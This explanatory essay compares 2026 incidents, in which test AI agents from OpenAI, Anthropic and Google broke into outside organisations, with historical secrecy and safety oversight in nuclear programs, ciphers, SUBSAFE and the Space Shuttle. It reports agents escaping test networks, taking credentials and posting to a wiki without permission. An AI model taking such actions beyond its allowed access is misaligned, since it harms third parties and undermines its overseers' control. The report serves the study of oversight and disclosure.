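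### How the AI break-ins of 2026 became public

OpenAI's agents began attacking Hugging Face on July 11, according to Tom's Hardware. Hugging Face announced the attack itself on July 16, when its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* points out that Hugging Face didn't yet know whose agent it was. OpenAI didn't know either.

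Willison (2026) describes what happened next in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that same day, apparently worried that it was a victim too. OpenAI got in touch again on July 20 because its own investigation had found stolen Hugging Face credentials that needed canceling. Hugging Face had already canceled them, and OpenAI realized that the two companies were investigating the same attack. OpenAI (2026) told the public the next day.

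The public learned about the attack within days, but waited up to three months to hear about warning signs that might have allowed OpenAI to prevent it. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw agents reaching the internet without permission, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call decided that the test could continue, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports. OpenAI disclosed both events on August 26 and conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

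Another OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on June 18. The public found out 98 days later, on September 24, from the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026). Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell his government and had then sent an email to a public mailbox.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the delay from documents that a minister released to parliament. OpenAI's security team had the incident on record by August 12 but didn't send the email until September 10. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI said it had spent the time "validating and investigating the facts". Services Australia, the agency in charge, took the portal offline five days after the email arrived, so others had four more weeks to find the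 same hole while OpenAI checked.

The Australian government didn't rush to publish either. Services Australia took about a day and a half to notice the email, and the prime minister's office heard after nine days. In between, the agency's head of information security said he would seek a promise that OpenAI would publish nothing "without mutual agreement". The agency has also been slow to report its own data breaches. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* cites an audit of 165 breaches that the agency reported to the privacy regulator over seven years. The agency had known about 117 of them for at least 50 days before reporting them.

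OpenAI's admission about Hugging Face led Anthropic to check its own tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff reviewed 141,006 test runs and by July 24 had found break-ins at three organizations, the earliest in April. Anthropic began telling the victims on July 27 and published its findings on July 30, six days after the discovery but three to four months after the first break-in. The two victims it reached had not noticed the break-ins. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Anthropic later reported another incident, after a researcher had resigned over safety.

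Google's Gemini model broke into three companies in May during a test run by Irregular, a firm that also tests models for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Irregular notified the laboratories in late July. Google confirmed the break-ins on September 18, only after The Wall Street Journal had asked about them. It argued that it had no need to announce them because the model had done no harm, and compared the episode to a "bug bounty", in which a company pays outsiders to find its flaws (News, 2026, *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test*).

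Google had told the three hacked companies and the federal authorities about the breach, according to The Tribune's *Google's Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms*. Apparently none of them told the public, which matters for any plan that relies on companies reporting privately to the state.

### What the companies still choose to reveal

On August 7, a reporter asked Irregular whether any other clients had had the same problem, and the firm wouldn't say (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). The public knew of three affected companies that day and didn't learn of the fourth, Google, for another six weeks.

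OpenAI also did not disclose that its agents had written to outside websites. Researchers found about 17,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German wiki and published their findings in September. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted the next day that it hadn't disclosed the episode.

OpenAI then promised to publish incidents that are "ready for disclosure" within six business days, and those needing a minor investigation within twelve. If the twelve days had started on August 12, OpenAI would have had until August 28 to disclose the Medicare access. The promise is voluntary, and OpenAI presumably decides when an incident is ready. Tyler Johnston, who runs an AI watchdog called the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the US transparency laws passed so far wouldn't have covered these events. European reporting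 rules may not cover them fully either, because an internal model that OpenAI never planned to release carried out most of the Hugging Face attack.

Manifold Security, a company that sells protection against misbehaving agents, has counted 59 public incidents between July 2025 and September 2026. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* gives a median delay of 70 days between the agent's first action and disclosure. Companies fully explained the root cause in 24 percent of cases and named the exact model and version in 12 percent. A safety engineer at another laboratory would need both to avoid the same failure.

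### How long nuclear programs kept quiet

On September 29, 1957, a tank of liquid waste exploded at Mayak, a secret Soviet plutonium plant in the Urals, after its cooling system failed. The Soviet report to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) put the release at 20 million curies, about a tenth of which drifted across the surrounding countryside. Officials moved more than 10,000 people out over the next two years, generally without telling them why.

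Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet biologist living in exile in London, mentioned the disaster in New Scientist in 1976. The head of Britain's atomic energy authority dismissed the story as rubbish. Medvedev went through Soviet ecology journals and found studies of radioactive lakes and fish whose authors never said where the contamination had come from. The CIA had known about an accident for years but said nothing publicly until a freedom of information request forced it to release files in 1977. Soviet officials admitted the explosion in June 1989, nearly 32 years later.

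On the night of December 2, 1949, operators at Hanford, the American plutonium plant in Washington State, deliberately released radioactive iodine. They did this by processing uranium fuel that had cooled for about 16 days instead of the usual three months or so. The Air Force wanted to practice detecting Soviet plants by the gases they gave off. About 8,000 curies escaped, compared with perhaps 15 to 25 curies in the Three Mile Island reactor accident of 1979.

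In 1949, the Hanford nuclear site in Washington State deliberately released radioactive material into the air. People living downwind learned about it in February 1986, when the Department of Energy published 19,000 pages of records after pressure from journalists and local campaigners. A presidential advisory committee on radiation experiments investigated in the 1990s. Its instructions named 13 deliberate releases, and it found evidence of hundreds.

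On October 10, 1957, workers discovered a fire in a plutonium reactor at Windscale, on the coast of northwest England. The government couldn't hide the fire, because officials had to stop farmers selling milk across about 200 square miles, but it did hide most of the explanation. William Penney, the physicist who had led Britain's bomb program, ran the official inquiry and delivered his report on October 26. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan praised the report's honesty in his diary, but he feared that publishing it would turn the U.S. Congress against a nuclear agreement with Britain. He released a shorter account in November, and the full report stayed closed until January 1988.

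A government can hide a report from the public and still act on parts of it, as the British did after the fire. Further committees reviewed how the atomic energy authority was organized, and in 1960 the government set up an inspectorate for civilian reactors.

Soviet secrecy also kept safety problems from the people running the reactors. On November 30, 1975, fuel overheated and a fuel channel ruptured at the Leningrad nuclear power station, in a reactor of the type later used at Chernobyl. The accident showed that these reactors could become hard to control at low power. Tests in 1983 revealed a worse problem, which was that inserting the control rods to shut the reactor down could briefly raise its power if most of them had been pulled out.

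According to INSAG-7, the IAEA's 1992 report on Chernobyl, the chief designer told the power stations that he intended to restrict how far operators could withdraw the control rods. He never imposed the restriction, and the matter was apparently forgotten. Chernobyl's operators had a rule about keeping some rods in, but nobody had explained to them that breaking it could make an emergency shutdown dangerous. On April 26, 1986, with too few rods in the reactor, they pressed the shutdown button, and the reactor exploded seconds later.

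That August, Soviet officials admitted to some design weaknesses but mostly blamed the operators, and the IAEA largely accepted this. A new Soviet commission in 1991, and then INSAG-7, put much more of the blame on the design and on the failure to pass on the lessons of earlier accidents. Secrecy wasn't the only cause, since an open organization can also forget a planned safety rule. But if engineers elsewhere had been able to read about Leningrad, they could have asked what had happened to the rule.

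### The delays side by side

The table shows the time from each failure to the first public admission by the organization responsible or by a government. Windscale and Leningrad are exceptions because the delay there was in explaining what had gone wrong. The dates for the nuclear failures come from the official inquiries and government records.

| Failure | When it happened | When the public was told | Delay | What brought it out |
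|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | July 11, 2026 | July 21, 2026 | 10 days | The victim's own announcement on July 16 |
| OpenAI agent enters Medicare portal | June 18, 2026 | September 24, 2026 | 98 days | Australia's prime minister, after an email from OpenAI |
| Anthropic models break into three organizations | From April 2026 | July 30, 2026 | 3 to 4 months | Anthropic's review, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure |
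| Google model breaks into three companies | May 2026 | September 18, 2026 | About 4 months | Questions from a newspaper |
| Leningrad reactor accident | November 30, 1975 | 1992 (international report) | About 17 years | The inquiries after Chernobyl |
| Windscale fire | October 10, 1957 | January 1988 (full inquiry report) | 30 years | The normal release date for old British records |
| Mayak explosion | September 29, 1957 | June 1989 | Nearly 32 years | An exiled scientist, then a more open Soviet government |
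| Hanford release | December 2, 1949 | February 1986 | 36 years | Journalists and campaigners |

The biggest flaw in this comparison is that the table includes only failures that someone has disclosed. Suppose Heron's maker has ten serious failures in April 2026. It announces four of them within four months and hides the other six for twenty years. Anyone who checks in December will find four failures and conclude that the company discloses them fairly promptly. By then, no AI failure from April 2026 could have a recorded delay of more than about eight months, whereas historians have had seventy years to uncover what happened at Hanford.

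There is good reason to think that some AI failures stay hidden. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organizations around the world about incidents involving its agents. An OpenAI executive also agreed that the Medicare access might never have been discovered without the company's email.

The Soviet Union had no free press in 1957, so Mayak is weak evidence of what an American AI project could hide today. Hanford and Windscale are fairer comparisons because the United States and Britain had elections and independent newspapers. But both sites made plutonium for bombs early in the Cold War, when officials faced less pressure to explain themselves. These are also notorious cases rather than a random sample, and the American naval reactor program has combined secrecy with a good safety record. Companies can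 also hide failures for years. Engineers at General Motors encountered a faulty ignition switch in the early 2000s, but the company didn't recall the cars until 2014, after people had died.

So the table can't show that a state project would hide failures a hundred times longer than a company. It is better evidence that failures usually become public because someone outside the organization knows about them and is free to speak. Hugging Face, the Journal and Australia's prime minister all made failures public this way in 2026. If a classified American project's agents had attacked Hugging Face, the company could still have announced a break-in, but it might never have learned who was responsible. If the agents had attacked only other classified systems, nobody outside the government would have known.

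### Secret and open ciphers

Ciphers, the methods computers use to scramble messages, give a fairer comparison. The US government has produced some civilian cipher standards in secret and others in the open, and outside mathematicians have since tried to break both kinds.

The government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977 for civilian uses such as banking. IBM had designed it with secret advice from the NSA. The finished design was public, but neither IBM nor the NSA would fully explain how they had chosen its central tables of numbers, and many people suspected that the tables hid a backdoor.

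Critics who suspected the NSA of weakening the tables in DES were wrong. In 1990 the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a powerful attack that defeated several other ciphers but made little practical difference against DES. Don Coppersmith of IBM then revealed that his team had known about this kind of attack in 1974, had designed the tables to resist it, and had kept quiet at the NSA's request. DES users were protected, but for sixteen years designers elsewhere kept producing ciphers that were vulnerable to the attack.

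The NSA also made DES weaker. According to its own declassified history, the agency pressed IBM to shorten the key, the secret number that unlocks a message, from 64 bits to 48, and they settled on 56. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, two cryptographers outside government, complained before the standard took effect that a rich organization could simply try every key. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that tried about 90 billion keys a second. At that speed, trying all of them takes:

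2⁵⁶ ÷ 90 billion ≈ 800,000 seconds, or about nine days

By luck, the machine found the key in only 56 hours. Each extra bit doubles the work, so a 64-bit key could have taken six and a half years, and the 48-bit key the NSA wanted would have lasted less than an hour. The NSA had used its secret knowledge both to protect the cipher's users and to leave them exposed. Outsiders saw immediately that the key was short because its length was public, but they didn't learn that the tables were sound until the 1990s.

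In 1993 the White House proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls with a classified NSA cipher. The government would hold a copy of each chip's key so that investigators with legal authority could listen in. Officials invited five outside experts to study the cipher privately, and the experts found nothing wrong with it. The next year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, experimented with a prototype and found that users could keep the encryption while defeating the government's access.

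Blaze's discovery embarrassed the government but didn't put callers' privacy at risk. The flaw in the secret design was in its access system, which the five experts hadn't reported on. Their report covered the cipher, which seems to have been decent. After the NSA declassified it in 1998, cryptographers found an attack on a version with 31 of its 32 steps, but nobody has published a practical way to break the full cipher.

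NIST, the federal standards institute, chose a replacement for the DES encryption standard through an open competition. It announced the competition in 1997 and published 15 designs from around the world the following year so that anyone, including rival teams, could try to break them. Cryptographers broke one German entry within hours of its presentation. The NSA also gave its opinion of the finalists, so an open process could still draw on secret expertise.

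In 2000 NIST picked an encryption design by two Belgians, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. As foreigners, they couldn't normally have joined a Top Secret American project. Their design became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in 2001, and two years later the US government approved it for Top Secret information. After more than twenty years of public attacks, the best general shortcut known against the version with a 128-bit key cuts the work of finding the key to about a quarter of what trying every key would take, which is still far too much to be practical.

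Publishing a design doesn't help much if the people in charge ignore what readers find. In 2006 NIST issued a standard that included Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator developed by the NSA. Encryption needs unpredictable numbers, so anyone who can predict the generator's output may be able to read encrypted messages. A year later, Microsoft researchers Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson showed that whoever chose certain fixed numbers in the design could have kept a secret that made its output predictable. They didn't claim that the NSA had done so.

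NIST left the generator in its standard for years, and the security company RSA made it the default in one of its products. In September 2013, newspapers reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden suggested the NSA had deliberately weakened a standard. Within days, NIST advised people to stop using the generator, and it withdrew the generator in 2014, seven years after the warning. The NSA has never confirmed that it built in a backdoor, though one of its senior officials later called its continued support for the generator "regrettable".

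This history favors open review, but publishing an AI model is riskier than publishing a cipher. A well-designed cipher stays secure when everyone knows how it works, as long as the key is secret, so publishing it helps an attacker very little. Publishing Heron's weights would let an attacker use the model. The success of AES is therefore a good argument for publishing Heron's safety case and the methods used to test it, but a poor one for publishing the model.

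Outsiders also need to use Heron to find many of its flaws, because reading about a model rarely reveals how it will behave. Blaze found his flaw by testing a prototype without seeing the secret cipher inside it. A government could similarly let independent researchers test Heron without seeing its internals, choose which parts to attack, and publish what they find once the developer has had time to fix it.

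## Why have some government programs stayed safe and others not?

The US Navy keeps its reactor designs secret and says it has never had a reactor accident. NASA flew the Space Shuttle publicly and lost two orbiters and the 14 astronauts aboard. The government ran both programs, and the more secret one was safer, so neither state control nor secrecy can fully explain a program's safety record.

The most useful comparison comes from the investigation of the second Shuttle loss. *Report Volume I* (Columbia Accident Investigation Board, 2003) compared NASA with the Navy's reactor program and with SUBSAFE, the Navy's program for preventing submarines from flooding.

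### One office for every reactor

Captain Hyman Rickover, later an admiral, took charge of the Navy's new reactor office in 1948 and led the program for more than 33 years. The office is now called Naval Reactors. Its headquarters engineers make every major technical decision, and it keeps its own representatives at laboratories and shipyards. By law, it is responsible for a reactor from the first research to disposal, so if a pump design it approved causes trouble twenty years later, it has to deal with the problem.

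The director of the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program serves for at least eight years and has direct access to the secretaries of the Navy and Energy. A shipyard that is behind schedule can't easily outlast him or get his superiors to overrule him. He also helps choose the people who run the reactors. In his 2025 *Statement of Admiral William Houston*, the current director told senators that he had interviewed hundreds of officer candidates in his first year.

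Trainees spend 24 weeks at the Navy's nuclear power school and another 24 learning to run a working reactor, then must qualify again on their own ship. Rickover wanted operators to understand what to do and why, which is roughly the opposite of how the Army wanted to run Oak Ridge.

Naval Reactors writes and enforces its own safety standards, according to the National Nuclear Security Administration's *FY 2026 Congressional Budget Justification* (2025). The civilian Nuclear Regulatory Commission and its committee of outside experts have reviewed new naval designs, but they can't refuse the Navy a license.

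By December 2024, the Navy's reactors had operated for a combined total of more than 7,600 years. The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program (2025) reports that in that time there was no reactor accident and no release of radioactivity that harmed people or the environment.

This very good record rules out a badly run program, but it doesn't show that the Navy is safer than the civilian industry. If the Navy's true rate were one accident per 2,500 reactor-years, it would still have had about a 5 percent chance of getting this far without one. American civilian power stations have had one major meltdown, at Three Mile Island, in roughly 5,000 reactor-years. At that rate, the Navy would have had about a one in five chance of a clean record.

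The claim about radioactivity is easier for outsiders to check. The Navy has published environmental reports since the 1960s. The latest, *Environmental Monitoring and Disposal of Radioactive Wastes from U.S. Naval Nuclear-Powered Ships* (Mueller, Blackburn and Gellender, 2026), reports that all the Navy's ships and bases together released less than 0.002 curies of long-lived gamma radioactivity into harbors in 2025. The Environmental Protection Agency has also surveyed harbors in the past, with results consistent with the Navy's. Its scientists could do this with samples of mud and water, without seeing reactor drawings.

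But strict selection doesn't guarantee honest records. In 2007 the Navy found that sailors on the submarine Hampton had skipped daily checks of the reactor's water chemistry for weeks and forged the logs.

### Thresher and the start of SUBSAFE

The nuclear submarine Thresher sank off New England on April 10, 1963, killing all 129 people aboard. Navy investigators thought a seawater pipe had probably failed in the engine room. Spray would then have shorted out electrical equipment, and the reactor would have shut down. Without its main power, the submarine couldn't drive itself upward, and ice probably blocked the air lines the crew needed to empty the ballast tanks.

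Shipyard workers had recently used ultrasound to test 145 of the submarine's roughly 3,000 brazed pipe joints and found that about 14 percent of those tested were substandard. If those joints were typical, Thresher went to sea with around 400 substandard joints.

Naval Reactors doesn't count this as a reactor accident. That is fair in one sense, since Mueller and colleagues report that repeated surveys of the wreck found no sign of radioactivity escaping from the fuel. But if the inquiry was right, the reactor's protection system worked as designed and left the crew without the power they needed to survive. The Navy later developed a faster way to restart a reactor at sea.

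The loss of the submarine Thresher is about as close to a controlled experiment as this history offers. Its reactor and seawater pipes belonged to the same navy and were under the same secrecy, but Rickover's office controlled the reactor, while the pipes got ordinary shipyard treatment. This is only one case, and nobody can be certain which part failed, but it suggests that how the Navy managed the work mattered more than who owned it or how secret it was.

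The Navy started SUBSAFE two months later, borrowing ideas from Naval Reactors. The program aims only to keep water out of a submarine and to get it back to the surface if water comes in. It doesn't cover fires or weapons. When a shipyard worker set fire to the submarine Miami in 2012, the Navy scrapped the vessel because repairs were too expensive, but this wasn't a SUBSAFE failure.

Because the scope is narrow, the Navy can be very demanding about evidence. For a critical valve, inspectors want documents that identify the metal, record the work and give the results of tests on that valve. The Navy calls this documentation "objective quality evidence". Inspectors don't accept a manager's assurance that the shipyard always does good work.

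SUBSAFE also divides authority among three groups. Suppose a valve arrives late and the program manager, who is responsible for cost and schedule, wants to use a different one. Engineers in a separate technical office decide which substitutes are acceptable, and the manager can choose the cheapest of those. A safety office then checks that the shipyard has installed what the engineers approved. Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan, whose office held the technical authority in 2003, described the program to Congress in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*.

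From 1915 to 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, or one every three years. Since SUBSAFE began it has lost one, Scorpion, which sank in May 1968 with 99 men. The Navy had limited how deep Scorpion could dive and postponed part of its SUBSAFE work, so the submarine was never certified. But nobody knows why it sank, so it is unclear whether certification would have saved it.

The comparison somewhat overstates SUBSAFE's effect, because losses were already becoming rarer. Between the end of the Second World War and the loss of Thresher, the Navy lost three submarines in 18 years. At that rate it would have lost about ten more by now, or fewer given its smaller fleet. It has lost one, which is still a large improvement.

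### The Shuttle's missing safety margin

The Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986. Richard Feynman, the physicist who had lectured the engineers at Oak Ridge, served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident. In an appendix to its report, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 by working engineers to 1 in 100,000 by managers. He noted that if the managers were right, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

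NASA eventually flew 135 missions and lost two, or one in 68. The two estimates can be compared with that result:

| Estimated chance of loss per flight | Expected losses in 135 flights | Chance of two or more losses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (engineers) | 1.35 | 39% |
| 1 in 100,000 (managers) | 0.00135 | About 1 in a million |

The engineers were about right on average, though NASA later calculated that the risk on the earliest flights was closer to 1 in 10.

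The managers had grown used to damaged Shuttles coming home. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between sections of the booster rockets, and hot gas was never supposed to burn them. Gas damaged a ring on the second flight, in 1981, and then on several others. On one flight it burned a third of the way to the depth at which the ring would fail, and NASA described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that a part that isn't supposed to burn has no safety factor once it burns. He compared it to a bridge whose beam has cracked a third of the way through under an ordinary load.

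The evening before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued that the weather was too cold for the rings. NASA officials challenged them, and the company's managers overruled them. The evidence was stronger than the engineers' presentation suggested, because the discussion focused on flights with ring damage. Of the 24 earlier flights, the four coldest launches all had ring damage, compared with only three of the 20 warmer ones.

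The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this gradual change in standards "normalization of deviance". *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) explains how people came to treat abnormal problems as normal, first with the O-rings and later with the foam that destroyed Columbia.

Over 22 years, foam insulation repeatedly fell off the Shuttle's fuel tank and hit the orbiter, though it wasn't supposed to. Technicians repaired the damage after landing, and managers came to regard it as a maintenance issue. On January 16, 2003, a piece of foam hit Columbia's left wing 81.7 seconds after liftoff, according to *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight*. Engineers wanted pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers had already decided that the foam wasn't dangerous and saw no need for them. Columbia broke up while returning to Earth on February 1.

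In August 2002, NASA formed a team to learn from SUBSAFE, a better safety system. The team finished NASA's *NNBE Interim Report* (2002) on December 20, less than four weeks before Columbia's last launch.

### NASA and the Navy compared

The Challenger commission told NASA to create an independent safety office. NASA opened one, but most safety staff across the agency still got their funding from the programs they checked. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found one official at the Johnson Space Center who held several overlapping safety jobs and was expected to give an independent assessment of his own work. By then, NASA had listed 4,222 items whose failure could destroy a Shuttle and kill its crew, and granted waivers for 3,233 of them.

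At Naval Reactors, managers asked for dissenting views. If nobody disagreed with a proposal, the managers had to look for its faults themselves. More than 5,000 of the office's staff had also taken a course on the Challenger accident since 1996, while NASA hadn't used its own accidents to train new engineers in this way.

| | Naval Reactors | SUBSAFE | Space Shuttle in 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Reactors, from design to disposal | Flooding and recovery from it | The whole spacecraft and its missions |
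| Who controls technical requirements | Headquarters engineers | A separate technical office | Largely the Shuttle program |
| Exceptions to the rules | Headquarters decides | Few, approved outside the program | Common |
| Pressure from cost and schedule | Kept apart from technical decisions | Little | Strong, including on safety staff |
| Learning from accidents | Regular courses | Training on Thresher and Scorpion | A voluntary database |
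| Openness | Secret designs, published radiation data | Mostly closed | Mostly open |
| Record | No reactor accident reported | One loss since 1963, never certified | Two losses in 135 flights |

Secrecy is a poor explanation for the Navy's success, because the Soviet navy was even more secretive and had several fatal reactor accidents. A cooling failure on the submarine K-19 killed eight men within weeks in 1961, and an explosion during refueling killed ten in 1985. American military discipline doesn't explain it either, because a small Army reactor in Idaho exploded in January 1961 and killed its three operators after one of them pulled a control rod out too far.

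NASA's openness didn't prevent the loss of the Space Shuttle Columbia. Journalists and outside experts had known about the Shuttle's weaknesses since 1986, and several reviews had repeated the finding that the program's safety staff weren't independent enough. But the reviewers could only report problems, because they had no authority to stop a launch.

The board mainly concluded that the people who set and waive safety requirements shouldn't also have to worry about the budget and the launch date. SUBSAFE fits this well. Naval Reactors fits it less neatly, since the same office designs the reactors and polices them. But that office doesn't command the submarines or manage the rest of their construction. It also has to live with its mistakes for decades, because the reactor in a Virginia-class submarine is meant to run for 33 years without refueling.

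The Air Force's rocket launches also give the board's conclusion some support. The Aerospace Corporation, a federally funded research center, checks the rockets independently and tells the Air Force in writing when one is ready to launch. The board reported a failure rate of 2.9 percent for launches with this review, compared with 14.6 percent for commercial launches. The two groups probably differed in other ways, such as which rockets they used and how much customers would pay for reliability, so the review probably explains only part of the gap.

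There are also reasons to distrust the comparison with the Navy. The board chose programs that were already famous for safety, and its chairman was a retired admiral. NASA had a harder job, because a rocket has very little weight to spare, while a submarine can carry thicker pipes and a heavier reactor. The Navy also had far more practice. It has operated 273 reactor plants, according to NAVSEA, the command that builds and maintains its ships, while the Shuttles had spent only about three years in orbit by 2003.

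Even a perfectly organized NASA would probably have had a worse safety record than the Navy. Organization better explains why NASA kept flying with faults it knew about. NASA had years of warning about both the O-rings and the foam and could have grounded the Shuttle to fix them, but the people with the most reason to keep flying had too much say over whether the warnings mattered.

### What would carry over to AI?

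SUBSAFE's narrow scope would suit part of the work of making Heron safe. Without understanding how Heron thinks, an inspector can check and record which cables leave a test network, who can copy the weights, and whether the off switch works. A rule requiring such checks would have been useful to OpenAI in June 2026, when its staff saw an alert and let a test continue. Its agents attacked Hugging Face two weeks later. The decision to continue the test resembles NASA's treatment of the foam.

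Heron's behavior is much harder to certify. An engineer can calculate the pressure on a pipe joint at a given depth and test whether the joint will hold. Nobody can list every way a user might ask for help with a cyberattack, so there is no equivalent figure to test Heron's filter against. A Navy-style office could insist on excellent records of the 2,000 test requests, but those records would not show how the filter handles requests outside the test.

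Safety evidence also goes out of date faster for AI than for naval reactors. Over 75 years the Navy used 33 reactor core designs, or about one new design every two years, and kept the old ones running for decades. AI companies release new models within months and alter them between releases. Replacing one valve on a submarine leaves the certification records for the others valid, but retraining Heron to write better code could change how it responds to almost anything. The Navy handled this sort of uncertainty sensibly, by restricting a submarine's depth and maneuvers until inspectors had recertified it. A new version of Heron could similarly run without internet access until testers had repeated the important tests, though the company would have to accept a long delay each time.

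AI failures can be hard to reproduce because a model may answer the same request differently each time. Suppose Heron gives dangerous help once in 10,000 conversations, and an investigator tries 1,000 times to make it happen again. The chance of seeing even one failure is:

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10%

Nine times out of ten, the investigator would find nothing and might close the case. In a million conversations a day, Heron would still fail about 100 times.

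AI engineers do have some advantages over NASA. They can run thousands of identical copies of Heron at once, and a failed test doesn't kill anyone if the network is properly closed. If they save the full conversation, the exact version of the model and its random settings, they can often replay a failure. The space shuttle flew 135 times in thirty years. Heron's testers could run more tests than that in a few minutes, so deciding what to test is harder for them than running enough tests.

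Some of the Navy's practices don't depend on the technology. An AI project could pay its safety staff from a separate budget, ask for dissent and require someone outside the project to approve every exception. It could also count the exceptions, because a manager who sees that thousands have already been approved might question them.

The Navy's experienced leadership would be harder to copy. Rickover and his team learned about reactors at Oak Ridge in the 1940s, when the government controlled the field, and they knew enough to argue with their contractors. Most of today's AI experts work for AI companies. An eight-year term would help a director resist pressure, but a director appointed in 2018, before OpenAI released GPT-2, would have had to relearn much of the subject several times. Even with all of Rickover's legal powers, a government AI office without engineers who could tell when a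 company was wrong would mostly have to trust what the company told it.

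## Is a government as strict with itself as with companies?

Governments are usually less strict with themselves than with companies, as far as anyone has measured. Naval Reactors has done a good job of policing the reactors it designs, but other American agencies that inspected their own work let serious hazards build up for decades. Regulators can also trust private companies too much, as they did with Boeing, so keeping AI development private doesn't guarantee strict oversight either.

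### Splitting the Atomic Energy Commission

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946 to take over the wartime bomb program. A 1954 law required it both to encourage private nuclear power and to regulate its safety, according to the *History* of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). These jobs conflicted because a strict safety ruling could slow the industry that the commission was supposed to build up.

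In the early 1970s, the commission had to decide whether reactors' emergency cooling systems worked. These systems are supposed to flood the core before the fuel melts if a pipe breaks and the reactor loses its cooling water. In small-scale tests in Idaho, the emergency water ran out through the break instead of reaching the core. At public hearings, some of the commission's own experts said they doubted the calculations behind its licensing rules.

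On October 11, 1974, President Ford signed the law breaking up the commission (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). The NRC took over regulation the next January with about 2,000 of the staff. More than 6,000 others went to a research agency that became part of the Department of Energy in 1977.

The split didn't immediately make the new regulator strict. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a presidential commission found signs that the NRC still had the old promotional attitude. But its inspectors no longer worked for an agency whose job was to get more power stations built.

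Congress left the weapons plants out of this arrangement, so the Department of Energy kept making nuclear weapons and checking the safety of its own work. GAO's *Clear Strategy on External Regulation Needed for Worker and Nuclear Facility Safety* (1998) traces the exemption to worries about national security. The law requires any "person" who runs a reactor to get an NRC license, but it defines "person" to exclude the department and its contractors (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, 2025).

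### Rocky Flats and the Safety Board

The Rocky Flats plant near Denver made plutonium cores for nuclear weapons. Rockwell International ran it for the Department of Energy, which wanted the cores, inspected the plant and paid Rockwell bonuses. On June 6, 1989, more than 70 agents from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) raided the plant. They got in by arranging a meeting about a supposed threat from environmental activists.

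Rockwell pleaded guilty in 1992 to ten environmental crimes, including storing hazardous waste illegally and polluting streams, and paid $18.5 million. The plea didn't cover the most alarming allegation, that the plant had secretly burned waste at night. The department had known about some of the problems. An internal memo from 1986 described some of the plant's waste facilities as illegal. Members of the grand jury wanted department officials charged, but prosecutors didn't charge any.

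After the raid, the department also admitted that about 28 kilograms of plutonium, enough for several bombs, had collected in the plant's ventilation ducts. The plant stopped making cores in late 1989 and never restarted.

The agents could investigate the waste because a court had ruled in 1984 that a federal hazardous-waste law applied to the department. Before that, according to GAO, the department and its predecessors had paid little attention to their effect on the environment. No outside regulator had similar power over nuclear safety, so none could have closed the plant because of the plutonium in its ducts.

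Congress had already authorized a watchdog, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, in September 1988. *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Sosson, 2026) attributes this to growing concern about safety at the weapons plants. The Board has up to five members, and its staff can enter the plants, see classified information and demand reports.

The Secretary of Energy must answer the Board's formal recommendations publicly but doesn't have to follow them, according to Exchange Monitor. The Board can't license a plant, fine a contractor or order work to stop. The law still describes the secretary as both "operator and regulator" of the plants.

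In 1995 an advisory committee told the Department of Energy that "self-regulation has failed" and that secrecy had shielded it from public scrutiny. The department endorsed outside regulation the next year but never sent Congress the bill it had promised. GAO found that the department instead began a trial in which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) would simulate regulation at a few sites. The first three had no reactors or weapons plants, and the NRC thought it could regulate one of them with a fifth of one employee's time.

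Opponents of outside regulation warned that lawsuits and delays could block even the safety upgrades that old plants needed. The worry was reasonable, but a trial at such simple sites couldn't settle it. A decade later, GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2008) found that the department still regulated more than 200 "high-hazard" nuclear facilities itself.

A president can also weaken the Board simply by not nominating members. It needs three for a quorum, and it fell to two when its former chair retired in January 2025 (DNFSB Office of the Inspector General, 2025). By late October it had one, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum* (2025). The staff kept inspecting plants, and senior officials could still demand reports. But The Spokesman-Review reported that after a year without a quorum the Board would lose the power to issue formal recommendations,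 which the secretary has to answer.

### Violations at public and private facilities

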